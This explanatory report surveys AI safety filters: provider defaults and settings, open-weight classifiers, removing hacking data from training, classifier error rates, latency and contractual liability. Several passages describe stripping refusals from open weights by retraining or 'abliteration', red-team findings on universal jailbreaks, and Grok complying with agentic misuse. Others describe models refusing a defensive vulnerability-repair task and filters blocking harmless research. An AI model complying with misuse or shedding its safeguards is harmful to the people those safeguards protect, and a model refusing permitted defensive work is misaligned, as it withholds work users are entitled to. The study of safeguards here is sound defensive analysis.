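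The seller can also affect who reads flagged conversations. Anthropic runs Claude on Microsoft's platform, and its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that Anthropic's safety systems can flag content for Anthropic to review even when the model runs on Azure's computers. On Bedrock, AWS stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review what a classifier flags, but it doesn't share the stored conversations with Anthropic. A hospital might accept one of these arrangements and reject the other, even for the same model.

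Customers eligible for Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can use Fable on Bedrock with zero data retention until 31 December 2026. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS stores only the traffic that a classifier flags, and eligible customers can ask for an exemption.

### Why nobody can impose a filter on downloaded weights

When a developer uses Claude or Gemini, every request passes through servers that the provider or its cloud partner controls, so they can run a classifier on it. A downloaded model runs on the user's machine, and the company that made it never receives the request. The company can publish a classifier alongside the model and require people to use it as a condition of the licence, but it can't stop someone from running the model without the classifier.

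Trained refusals are also easier to remove from an open-weight model. Anyone with the weights can train the model further on examples of compliance, or edit the weights to suppress refusals, a technique known as abliteration. If the maker later finds a serious flaw, it can't recall the copies people already have.

Some open-weight models don't refuse much to begin with. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US government's CAISI tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the model helped with exploit development and offensive hacking without refusing. It was much less capable than the leading US models on these tasks, but the strongest open-weight model the two had tested.

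An open-weight model can still have compulsory filters when people use it through a company's servers. For example, the French company Mistral offered a preview of its largest model through its API on 6 October 2026, and it gave cybersecurity partners and state authorities the same model with "reduced moderation", according to its *Introducing Mistral Large 4*. This resembles Google's Fairwind programme for Gemini 4 Argon.

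Three weeks later, on 29 October, Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported that companies could now run the model themselves. Google kept its cyber safeguards in place when it released Argon to the public, but Mistral can't enforce any moderation on a downloaded copy. However, the model has a trillion parameters and needs expensive computers, so many people will still rent access from a host that can add a filter.

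Mistral presents the lack of control as an advantage. It argues that a provider's refusals can stop defenders from investigating flaws, and that losing access to a model during an attack is itself a security risk. The US government's withdrawal of Fable in June shows that access can be lost. In one test, which requires a model to reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it, Mistral Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task.

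The test measures willingness as well as skill, so that result doesn't mean Mistral's model is the best at security work. The result does support the complaint that filters and refusals block useful defensive work, and it is consistent with OpenAI's finding that Astra rarely completes proof-of-concept attacks for ordinary users. But an attacker can download the same weights, and Mistral can't check who is using them.

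### Classifiers for people who run their own models

Someone who wants to filter an open-weight model can use a hosted service or download a classifier. Bedrock's guardrails work without a Bedrock model, and AWS gives the example of checking the output of a Mistral model running on a laptop. The text has to be sent to AWS, which may be a problem for a company that chose an open model to keep its data private. A downloaded classifier avoids this because it can run on the same machine as the model.

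Meta, Google and OpenAI have all published classifiers of this kind. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma come with preset lists of harms, such as hate speech and dangerous content, though developers can adapt the definitions somewhat. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a policy the developer has written and uses reasoning to classify text against it. It comes in versions with roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters.

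A classifier with fixed categories learns them during training. Suppose a dating site wants to stop users from asking their matches for money. If no category covers this, the site has to retrain the classifier on new examples. With a classifier that reads a policy, the site can write the rule in plain English and start using it the same day. The site can also change the rule if it blocks people who are only offering to split a bill.

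Mistral's Shieldstral, released in August 2026, shows how a small model can do this. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* describes a request with three parts:

- instructions, which say how strict to be and can define what counts as unsafe
- one yes-or-no question, such as whether the message asks for money
- the text or image to judge.

Shieldstral doesn't write out an explanation. It computes a raw score for the answer "yes" and another for "no", and then converts them into a number between 0 and 1. If the raw scores are *y* and *n*, the result is

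e^*y* / (e^*y* + e^*n*).

For example, raw scores of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" give about 0.88. A site with a threshold of 0.80 would block the message, while one with a threshold of 0.90 would let it through. The model has 3 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory, so even a small business could afford it. gpt-oss-safeguard is slower because it writes out its reasoning first, but that reasoning can help a developer work out why it blocked something.

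Such a classifier is difficult to train because, if it is trained repeatedly on the same few policies, it might memorise those categories and ignore the wording of a new policy. Mistral therefore paired easily confused policies and had an LLM rewrite safe text so that it broke one policy but not the other. For example, a text might encourage violence without threatening anyone in particular. The classifier has to distinguish between the two policies to score the text correctly on both.

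Writing a policy also gives the developer more chances to make mistakes. The policy "Does this message ask for money?" might flag a charity appeal that the site wants to allow. The maker of a classifier with fixed categories can test each category thoroughly before release, but nobody can test every policy developers might write, so each developer has to collect examples and test their own.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from training

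Users of open models can leave out a filter, so some developers try to make the model itself less dangerous. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting flaws as training continued. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

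Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, testing both on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The table shows these results and two others from the same test, as reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

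| Model | Share of exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the data lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points the new training would otherwise have added. The released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

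There are two likely reasons for this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the new model kept whatever security capabilities K3 had. Hacking also depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. A model that can find and repair a memory error in a large program can also do much of what is needed to exploit one, and Moonshot couldn't remove that ability without making the model worse at the work its customers want it to do.

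Moonshot said it didn't want its open release to push the most advanced hacking abilities any further, and it ranked K3.1 Pro below closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking code that nobody has reviewed for years. But closed models come with classifiers and account bans, so an open model isn't less dangerous in practice just because it's less capable. The comparison with DeepSeek supports Moonshot's case better, because an attacker could already download a model that scored higher on the same test.

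Users can't undo the removal of knowledge as easily as they can switch off a filter, because restoring the missing ability takes new training data, computing power and some expertise. The disadvantage is that the maker would have to give trusted users a different version of the model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can relax a classifier for vetted defenders by changing settings.

### xAI: from written instructions to training

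xAI, the company behind the Grok models, uses a fixed filter for a few dangerous subjects and leaves the rest to the model. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes filters that reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and CSAM, both on the API and in xAI's own applications. Much of the other protection came from the system instructions, where xAI told Grok to refuse requests that showed a clear intent to cause serious harm. It also warned Grok there about jailbreaks. With these measures, Grok 4 answered at most 1% of the harmful requests in xAI's chat tests, even when they included jailbreaks.

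According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026), the company relies more on training. It trained the model to reason about the refusal policy and kept an input filter for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. That filter stops almost all direct requests on those subjects. xAI didn't describe a separate cyber filter because it found that Grok's hacking ability didn't exceed that of other leading models.

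Grok 4.20 also follows system instructions more closely, including harmful ones. In an automated test of Grok as an agent, it went along with misuse in 18% of cases, and in 32% when the system instructions encouraged misuse. For the older Grok 4, the rate was 16% either way. This is a particular problem on an API, where the developer usually writes the system instructions. Developers have no setting to turn off xAI's trained refusals, but a malicious developer may be able to weaken them through the system instructions.

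Neither card describes a way for developers to adjust the input filters, so these filters are closer to OpenAI's compulsory biology checks than to Gemini's adjustable filters. Later Grok models may have different safeguards.

### Mistral: a free tool the developer has to use

Mistral's moderation service is optional, like OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) introduced it in November 2024 as the same service Mistral used in its own chatbot, Le Chat. The current model dates from March 2026 and can also detect jailbreaks. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2* (2026) lists it as free.

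It has 11 categories, and some are unusual for a safety classifier. Three cover tailored medical, financial and legal advice. These can help a business avoid liability as well as harm. For example, a bank may want to block "Should I put my savings into this fund?" to keep its chatbot from giving personal investment advice, even though the question is harmless.

Developers can send text to the service and decide for themselves what to do with the scores. Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* also describes custom guardrails, which developers can add to a request so that Mistral blocks prompts that score too high. The developer sets a threshold between 0 and 1 for each category, and a threshold of 1 turns the category off.

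Custom guardrails check only the input, so a developer who also wants to check answers has to send them to the moderation service separately. Developers can also use the "block_on_error" setting to make Mistral reject a request if the check itself fails, whereas Azure lets requests through unfiltered when its filter is unavailable. The developer of a children's tutoring service would probably prefer to show an error, while the developer of a company's internal search tool might prefer to keep it working.

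### How the services compare

The dates below are those of the newest documentation for each arrangement. Several pages have no publication date, so for most of them the table gives a month when the wording was current.

| Service | Default | What can change, and who can change it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure's content filters | On at medium for four kinds of harm; jailbreak and protected-material checks also on | Any customer can change the thresholds; only approved managed customers can turn the four main filters off | June 2026; approval rule, December 2025 |
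| Bedrock Guardrails | Off until the customer creates a guardrail and refers to it | The customer chooses the rules and their strength | September 2026 |
| Bedrock's abuse detection | On, including checks for CSAM in images | No customer setting for the CSAM check; eligible customers can get exemptions from some data storage | October 2026 |
| Google Cloud's CSAM classifier for Claude | On for images in requests | No customer setting described | Undated |
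| xAI's input filters | On for restricted chemical and biological knowledge | No developer setting described | April 2026 |
| Mistral's custom guardrails | Off until the developer adds one | The developer chooses the categories and thresholds | August 2026 |
| Mistral Large 4, downloaded | No filter that Mistral can enforce | Whoever runs the model can add or remove filters | October 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, downloaded | No filter that Moonshot can enforce; less hacking material in training | Whoever runs the model can add filters or train it further | October 2026 |

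## What does an added classifier catch, and whom does it wrongly block?

A classifier can catch nearly every harmful request and still be wrong about most of what it blocks, because so few requests are harmful. In independent tests, the same service may detect one kind of harm well and miss another almost completely. No published test seems to compare a Gemini model with its adjustable filters on and off.

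### When harm is rare, most blocks are mistakes

Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are real attempts to get dangerous help, and its classifier catches 95 of those attempts. The harm rate and the catch rate are assumptions. We can use the two refusal figures Anthropic has reported for its weapons classifiers, 0.05% and 0.38%, as the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
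|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 95 | About 5,000 | About 1.9% |
| 0.38% | 95 | About 38,000 | About 0.25% |

In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the false positive rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

*rh* / (*rh* + *f*(1 − *h*)).

When *h* is tiny, the second term makes up most of the denominator. For half the blocks in this example to be correct, the classifier could block only 95 harmless requests, or about one in 105,000. A rate of 0.05% would block one in 2,000.

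At the lower rate, the classifier blocks about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. That may still be acceptable when the harmful requests are about biological weapons. But a single block is very weak evidence that a user means harm, so a provider that closed accounts after one block would mostly punish innocent people.

A much larger share of the same classifier's blocks would be correct on a forum where 5% of messages are abusive. Of 10 million messages, it would correctly block 475,000 and, at the higher false positive rate, wrongly block about 36,000, so about 93% of its blocks would be correct.

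### Hate speech and the people it targets

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services with more than 5 million queries between March and August 2024. The table shows the results on two of the four datasets. Civil Comments contains long comments with mostly explicit hate, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied hate.

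| Service | Civil Comments: harmless text flagged | Civil Comments: hateful text missed | SBIC: harmless text flagged | SBIC: hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language API | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
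| Perspective API (Jigsaw, a Google sister company) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Google's service missed very little explicit hate, but only because it flagged more than half of the harmless comments too. OpenAI's missed about a quarter of the explicit hate and more than half of the implied hate. Implied hate is harder to recognise than a slur because it may rely on a stereotype and contain no offensive word.

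Some of these errors come from badly chosen thresholds. On ToxiGen, a largely machine-written dataset of implied hate, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. But it would score a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts.

The errors affect some groups more than others. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often treated words for a group, such as "black", as signs of hate. The services wrongly flagged people who were arguing against hate speech or reclaiming a slur used against them, and missed implied hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. In one test of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service labelled 385 as toxic, so at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts were false positives.

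These figures don't describe the filters in Gemini or Azure OpenAI, which are different products. OpenAI also replaced its moderation model in September 2024, just after the audit. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) acknowledges that the new model may still be biased against some demographic groups. It also reports a score for each category that summarises precision and recall across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect.

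| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.950 |
| Harassment | 0.832 |
| Hate | 0.790 |
| Illicit acts | 0.747 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.673 |
| Harassment with threats | 0.637 |

These scores depend partly on how common each kind of content was in the test data, so they aren't a strict ranking. But the gaps are wide enough that a developer should test a separate threshold for each category.

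### Other languages, and messages from bystanders

Classifiers often do worse outside standard English. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which hate speech models associated features of African-American English with hate.

A more recent test found no such drop in Ukrainian. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms on platforms with young users. On English text, it caught 88.6% of harmful messages and flagged 1.3% of harmless ones. On text originally written in Ukrainian, it caught 92.6% and flagged 4.3%. The service also did well on Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, though that sample had only 95 messages.

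Even with a false positive rate of 1.3%, only about 41% of a classifier's flags would be correct if 1% of a platform's messages were harmful. If 10% were harmful, about 88% of the flags would be correct.

The service's main weakness was in catching reports of harm to someone else. It caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators and 89.9% from victims describing ongoing harm, but only 63.6% of reports from third parties. A child who writes "they're making Sam send them money" may use none of the perpetrator's language, but an adult should see that message. Tuzhykov ran this test without the service's settings for reports of harm, so a developer who uses them may get better results.

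The headline results may be optimistic. LLMs wrote all the test messages, and the service caught only 19 of the 28 harmful messages written by a model not used for the rest. The software company ImproveIT Solutions commissioned and paid for the study. But the data and code are public, so other researchers can check the results.

### Harm that the classifier doesn't recognise

In November 2024, a ChatGPT user lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency after running ChatGPT-written code that sent the user's wallet key to a scam website. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) tested how often LLMs make this mistake when a developer asks for ordinary code. It collected 1,377 requests that had led four older models to include scam addresses, and tried them on seven newer models. Depending on the model, between 12.9% and 47.3% of the requests produced malicious code.

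They then checked whether general-purpose safety classifiers would catch the malicious code. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of 3,452 malicious outputs, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 291, or 8.4%. Nvidia's guardrail software, NeMo Guardrails, caught at most 0.7% of any model's malicious outputs.

This isn't surprising, because the code contains nothing violent, hateful or sexual. The only sign of harm is a web address, and a classifier can't detect from the text alone that criminals control it. Chen and colleagues recommend checking each address against databases of known scams, which would catch far more of this code than lowering a harm threshold.

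### Researchers and specialists

People who study harmful content are among those a safety filter is most likely to block. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) used Gemini to judge whether TikTok posts were harmful. Gemini's safety layer blocked about 1.1% of the inputs, mostly in the categories the audit was meant to measure. Among posts found by searching, it blocked about 4.8% of those in the nudity category and almost none about gambling or drugs. The audit therefore underestimated how common nudity was, but the missing posts could change its headline rates by no more than 1 to 3 percentage points.

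Filters can also block material unrelated to harm. *Bridging vision language model (VLM) evaluation gaps* (2025) tested Gemini on standard computer vision images, and Gemini's safety filter blocked 2% of the tasks. The researchers could loosen the text settings, but loosening the image settings required a higher-tier account.

SecureBio's test of Astra is still the clearest evidence on biology. There is less evidence on medicine. The Frontier Model Forum says an overcautious model may decline medical questions, but it is describing trained refusals, which removing a classifier wouldn't fix.

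### Does Gemini need the filters?

Google argues that the adjustable filters can be left off because the model is safe enough by itself. In June 2024, researchers at Stanford (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on AIR-Bench, a large set of risky requests, with its filters set to BLOCK_NONE. Testing Google's argument would also require the same run with the filters on.

The scam study is the closest substitute. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced malicious code for 12.9% of the 1,377 requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, followed by GPT-5 at 22.0%. But Gemini completed only 799 requests, and Chen and colleagues attribute 553 of the failures to content filtering. Among completed requests, Gemini's rate was 22.3% and GPT-5's was 24.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

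If Gemini had answered the 553 blocked requests and written malicious programs 22.3% of the time, it would have produced about 123 more of them. Its overall rate would then have been about 21.9%, almost the same as GPT-5's. By this estimate, the blocking also withheld about 430 harmless programs, or 3.5 for each malicious one. This assumes that the blocked requests were no riskier than the others.

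Blocking made Gemini 2.5 Pro safer on this test, but it's unclear what blocked the requests, because the researchers count filter blocks and refusals together and didn't compare filter settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose adjustable filters are also off by default, had only one blocked request. Unless the researchers used different settings for the two models, the adjustable filters probably don't explain Pro's 553 blocked requests.

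Scores from standard benchmarks give some reason to doubt Google's argument. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) and *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) collect results from Stanford's tests. HarmBench and AIR-Bench test how models handle harmful requests. XSTest pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar requests that are dangerous, so a model that refuses everything scores badly. Higher scores are better in every column.

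| Model | HarmBench | AIR-Bench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

Gemini was the best of the four at XSTest but did much worse than Claude and GPT-5 on harmful requests. On HarmBench it was level with Llama 4 Maverick. We would expect this from a provider that prioritizes avoiding unnecessary refusals. But the listings don't give the filter settings, and the Claude and GPT-5 scores may include the effect of their providers' compulsory classifiers. Google has since released several newer models.

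### What filters add to other models

Tests on other models show that a filter can help, though by very different amounts. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025), strict filtering cut the share of malware requests that succeeded from 48% to 38%. The test used only 50 malware prompts per configuration, so the improvement amounts to about five prompts.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a stronger effect in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They found that nearly every jailbreak technique they tried could be detected by at least one safety filter, but that the filters still needed a better balance between catching attacks and sparing harmless prompts. A developer who runs only one filter may get less coverage, because that filter may miss attacks that others catch.

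The industry group MLCommons grades models with and without external safeguards. In its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Mistral Large with output moderation received "Very Good", meaning it gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers as a reference system. Two smaller models without filters, Google's Gemma 2 and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 Mini, received "Good". Because these are different models, we can't tell from the grades how much of the gap comes from the filter.

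*UniSAFE* (2026) counted filter blocks and model refusals separately for image generation and other tasks. GPT-5 avoided harmful output more often than Gemini 2.5 on every task, but mostly by refusing or blocking requests rather than producing safe output.

### How much effort it takes to defeat layered safeguards

The UK's AI Security Institute tests safeguards by having its staff attack them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the staff had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested.

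However, the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two leading models released six months apart. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. It links the increase to added layers, including better safety training, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and faster repair of known jailbreaks. Because companies added these layers together, the result doesn't show how much the classifiers contributed.

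Protection was also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, gives figures of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The stronger protection against biological misuse fits providers' use of compulsory classifiers, which mostly cover a few severe dangers.

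Later results show that even the best-protected systems remain vulnerable. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against them. That spring, according to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

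In data from a public competition, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. So Google can't assume that a new Gemini model will need filters less than the last one just because it is more capable.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), a comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI, supports this. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 failed, and costs across the four models differed by more than a factor of 100. Gemini 4 Argon, which has extra safeguards, came out after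 this test.

### Delay and interrupted answers

Checking a complete answer before showing it can make a chat application feel much slower. If the model writes 60 tokens per second, the reader of a 600-token answer waits 10 seconds for the model to finish, and then for the classifier, instead of seeing the first words almost at once.

The developer can shorten the wait by checking the answer in sections. If the classifier examines 60 tokens at a time, the first section can appear after about a second plus the time for the check. But each check takes computing time, and a short section may be misleading. For example, a history answer might quote racist propaganda in its first paragraph and explain in the second why it was false. A classifier that sees only the first paragraph may block an answer it would have allowed if it had seen the whole text.

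The delay also depends on the type of classifier. According to the Frontier Model Forum, probes add very little delay, prompting a general-purpose LLM usually adds the most, and trained classifiers are often somewhere in between. Simple pattern matching is faster still and can find a phone number in a tutor's answer, but it can't recognise bullying that uses ordinary words.

Checking an answer as it streams avoids most of the wait, but a block may then cut it off after the user has read or copied part of it. Anthropic can signal such a block with a refusal event in the stream, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

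If the classifier is wrong, an interruption is also worse than an ordinary refusal. A program cut off halfway probably won't run, though half an essay might still be useful, and an agent stopped after changing some files may leave a project broken. For programs, checking the finished output is often better, since nobody needs to read the code as it appears.

### One model, two applications

Suppose a company uses the same Gemini model for a children's tutor and a fiction tool for adults. It can choose a threshold for each by comparing the cost of the two kinds of error. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is harmful, *M* the cost of showing a harmful answer and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Showing the answer has an expected cost of *pM*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

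*p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*).

For the tutor, the company might decide that showing a child one sexually explicit answer is as bad as blocking 20 harmless ones. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 0.05. A blocked pupil can usually ask again in different words.

For the fiction tool, most of the "harmful" text is what the customer asked for. A villain's threat to the hero hurts nobody, but blocking it ruins the scene. The company might decide that wrongly blocking one scene is as bad as showing four unwanted ones, which gives a threshold of 0.80.

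Gemini's settings use four ratings instead of exact probabilities, so the company has to translate these thresholds into blocking levels. A reasonable starting point might be:

| Category | Children's tutor | Adult fiction tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE | BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH, or OFF if the tool allows erotica |
| Harassment | BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE | OFF |
| Hate speech | BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE | BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH |
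| Dangerous content | BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE | BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH |

The tutor doesn't use the strictest level everywhere because it has to teach difficult subjects. A lesson about the Holocaust needs to describe antisemitism, and a chemistry lesson may need to explain why two cleaning products are dangerous together. The company should also test the sexually explicit filter on biology lessons about reproduction.

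The tutor also needs a check on what the children write, since a filter on Gemini's answers could miss a pupil's message about self-harm. OpenAI's free moderation tool has a category for stated intent to self-harm, which the tutoring company could use to alert a trained adult. Given the weak results on third-party reports, the company should also give pupils an obvious way to report bullying, so that they don't depend on a classifier to detect it.

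The fiction tool could use more than one threshold. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that lets prompts through if they score below 0.3 and blocks them at 0.9 or above. For scores in between, the model writes an answer and the classifier judges that instead. A request for "a poisoning scene" might get an uncertain score, but the classifier could then check whether the finished scene contains a usable recipe. Readers would have to wait for this second check before seeing the scene.

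Both sets of levels are only first guesses, because a classifier's score may not match the true probability of harm and each application's users write differently. The company should collect real messages, have people label them and count the classifier's errors. A small sample isn't enough to establish a low error rate. In Tuzhykov's test, the service's detector for one type of payment fraud flagged none of about 115 harmless English messages, but the true false positive rate could still have been as high as 3.2%. By the same method, the company would need about 3,800 harmless messages with no false flags to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

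## Who is responsible when a developer leaves a filter off?

The providers' contracts make the developer mostly responsible. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all set rules for how people may use the applications their customers build, and a filter's default setting doesn't change those rules. The law adds few duties for ordinary offensive content. It is much stricter about CSAM, and about catastrophic misuse, where the duties fall on the company that makes the model. Courts have decided very little about who is liable when a safeguard is missing or fails.

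### What the contracts require

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) make developers "responsible for determining the necessary and appropriate safety settings". Under an earlier version, developers were to lower the settings only if necessary, which made sense when the filters were on by default. With the new wording, a developer who has never looked at the settings is still responsible for them.

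Both versions warn that applications with "less restrictive safety settings" may need Google's review and approval, but neither defines "less restrictive". If it means less restrictive than the current default, which is Off, no application could trigger a review, because no setting is looser. If it means less restrictive than medium blocking, most Gemini applications could need one. The clause is probably best read as letting Google require a review if it chooses to.

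OpenAI used to review applications before launch. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and two weeks later it replaced registration with monitoring. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) mention its moderation tools but don't require developers to use them. Some businesses do need prior approval, including services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models.

Anthropic has no adjustable filters. Its *Usage Policy* directs customers who need looser safeguards to the company's verification programmes. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

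All three companies forbid CSAM and attempts to bypass their safeguards, whatever the settings. They differ more on other uses.

| | Google (Gemini API) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser safeguards | May need Google's review | Trusted access or case-by-case exceptions | Verification programmes |
| Products for children | Not allowed | Allowed with a parent's consent and age-appropriate content | Allowed under extra guidelines |
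| Sexually explicit content for adults | Forbidden | No general ban | Forbidden |
| Medical advice | Not allowed | A licensed professional must be involved | A qualified person must review it, and the patient must know that AI helped |

Under the Gemini API's terms, a company can't build a children's tutor with the API, however strictly it sets the filters. Google Cloud has separate terms, which the company would have to check before using Gemini there.

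Google's rules still apply when a developer turns off an adjustable filter. A developer can set the sexually explicit category to Off, but an erotica application may still break those rules. The setting is more useful to a medical publisher or a moderation service, which may handle sexual text for a permitted purpose.

### Monitoring continues when the filter is off

According to Google's *Additional usage policies*, automated systems scan Gemini API traffic for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, the same four categories that the adjustable filters cover. Google keeps prompts and answers for 55 days for this purpose, and authorised employees may read what the systems flag.

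A developer who turns the filters off may therefore first learn about a problem from an email. Google may ask about the application, limit its use or suspend it. For serious violations, it may permanently end the developer's access to Gemini and other Google services. Developers can appeal account restrictions under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

For many of its models, however, Google Cloud may log a customer's prompts if its classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation, according to *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

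Anthropic tells customers that a block doesn't by itself mean they have broken the rules, which is sensible when real misuse is so rare.

### When an end user breaks the rules

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what end users do through its application. If an end user breaks the rules, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that person, and may suspend them itself if the customer is slow to act. It may also suspend the customer for breaking the agreement. Safety identifiers help OpenAI block one end user without cutting off the customer's other users.

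Google Cloud prohibits customers from letting their end users break its acceptable use policy. Anthropic applies its policy directly to end users as well as to the developer.

The OpenAI agreement also requires customers to indemnify OpenAI, which means covering its costs if someone sues over the customer's application. If a hobbyist pays OpenAI $600 in a year to run a public chatbot, the agreement caps most of what OpenAI could owe the hobbyist at $600. But if someone sues OpenAI over the chatbot, the hobbyist may owe far more, because the cap doesn't apply to indemnities. A hobbyist could rarely pay a large claim, so the clause gives OpenAI less protection than it appears to.

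A newer version from January 2026 still ties the cap to twelve months of payments, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. OpenAI's agreement for US government customers, approved in April 2026, keeps the clause on end users but drops the customer's indemnity. Federal law restricts agencies from making open-ended promises to pay, so a large company might not be able to negotiate the same terms.

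A developer who leaves a safety feature off can also lose protection against copyright claims. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) promise to cover customers if someone claims that an answer infringes copyright, unless the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" a relevant filtering or safety feature. Google's equivalent promise excludes customers who disregard, disable or circumvent its filters, according to the copy in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. Google describes the protection as conditional on responsible AI practices.

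The difference in wording could matter for a filter that is off by default. A developer who never turned it on clearly "did not use" it, but hasn't disabled it and may not have disregarded it. A court would probably also ask whether the filter had anything to do with copying, since leaving a hate speech filter off, for example, has no obvious connection to reproducing song lyrics.

### What the law requires for CSAM

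US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess, receive or distribute CSAM. The definition includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child, and pictures altered to show an identifiable child. A first offence of possession usually carries up to 10 years in prison, and distribution carries at least 5 years.

Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, an online provider that learns of apparent CSAM on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The REPORT Act of 2024 raised the maximum fine for a large provider to $850,000 for a first failure to report and $1 million for later ones. But section 2258A doesn't require providers to monitor their users or search for such material.

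US law therefore requires reports but doesn't require a filter. The law still largely explains why Google doesn't let customers turn its filter off, since hardly any of them could lawfully use that option. A company that did allow it would also find it harder to argue that it didn't know what its model was producing. In the EU, the AI Act has banned "nudification" apps and AI-generated CSAM since 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

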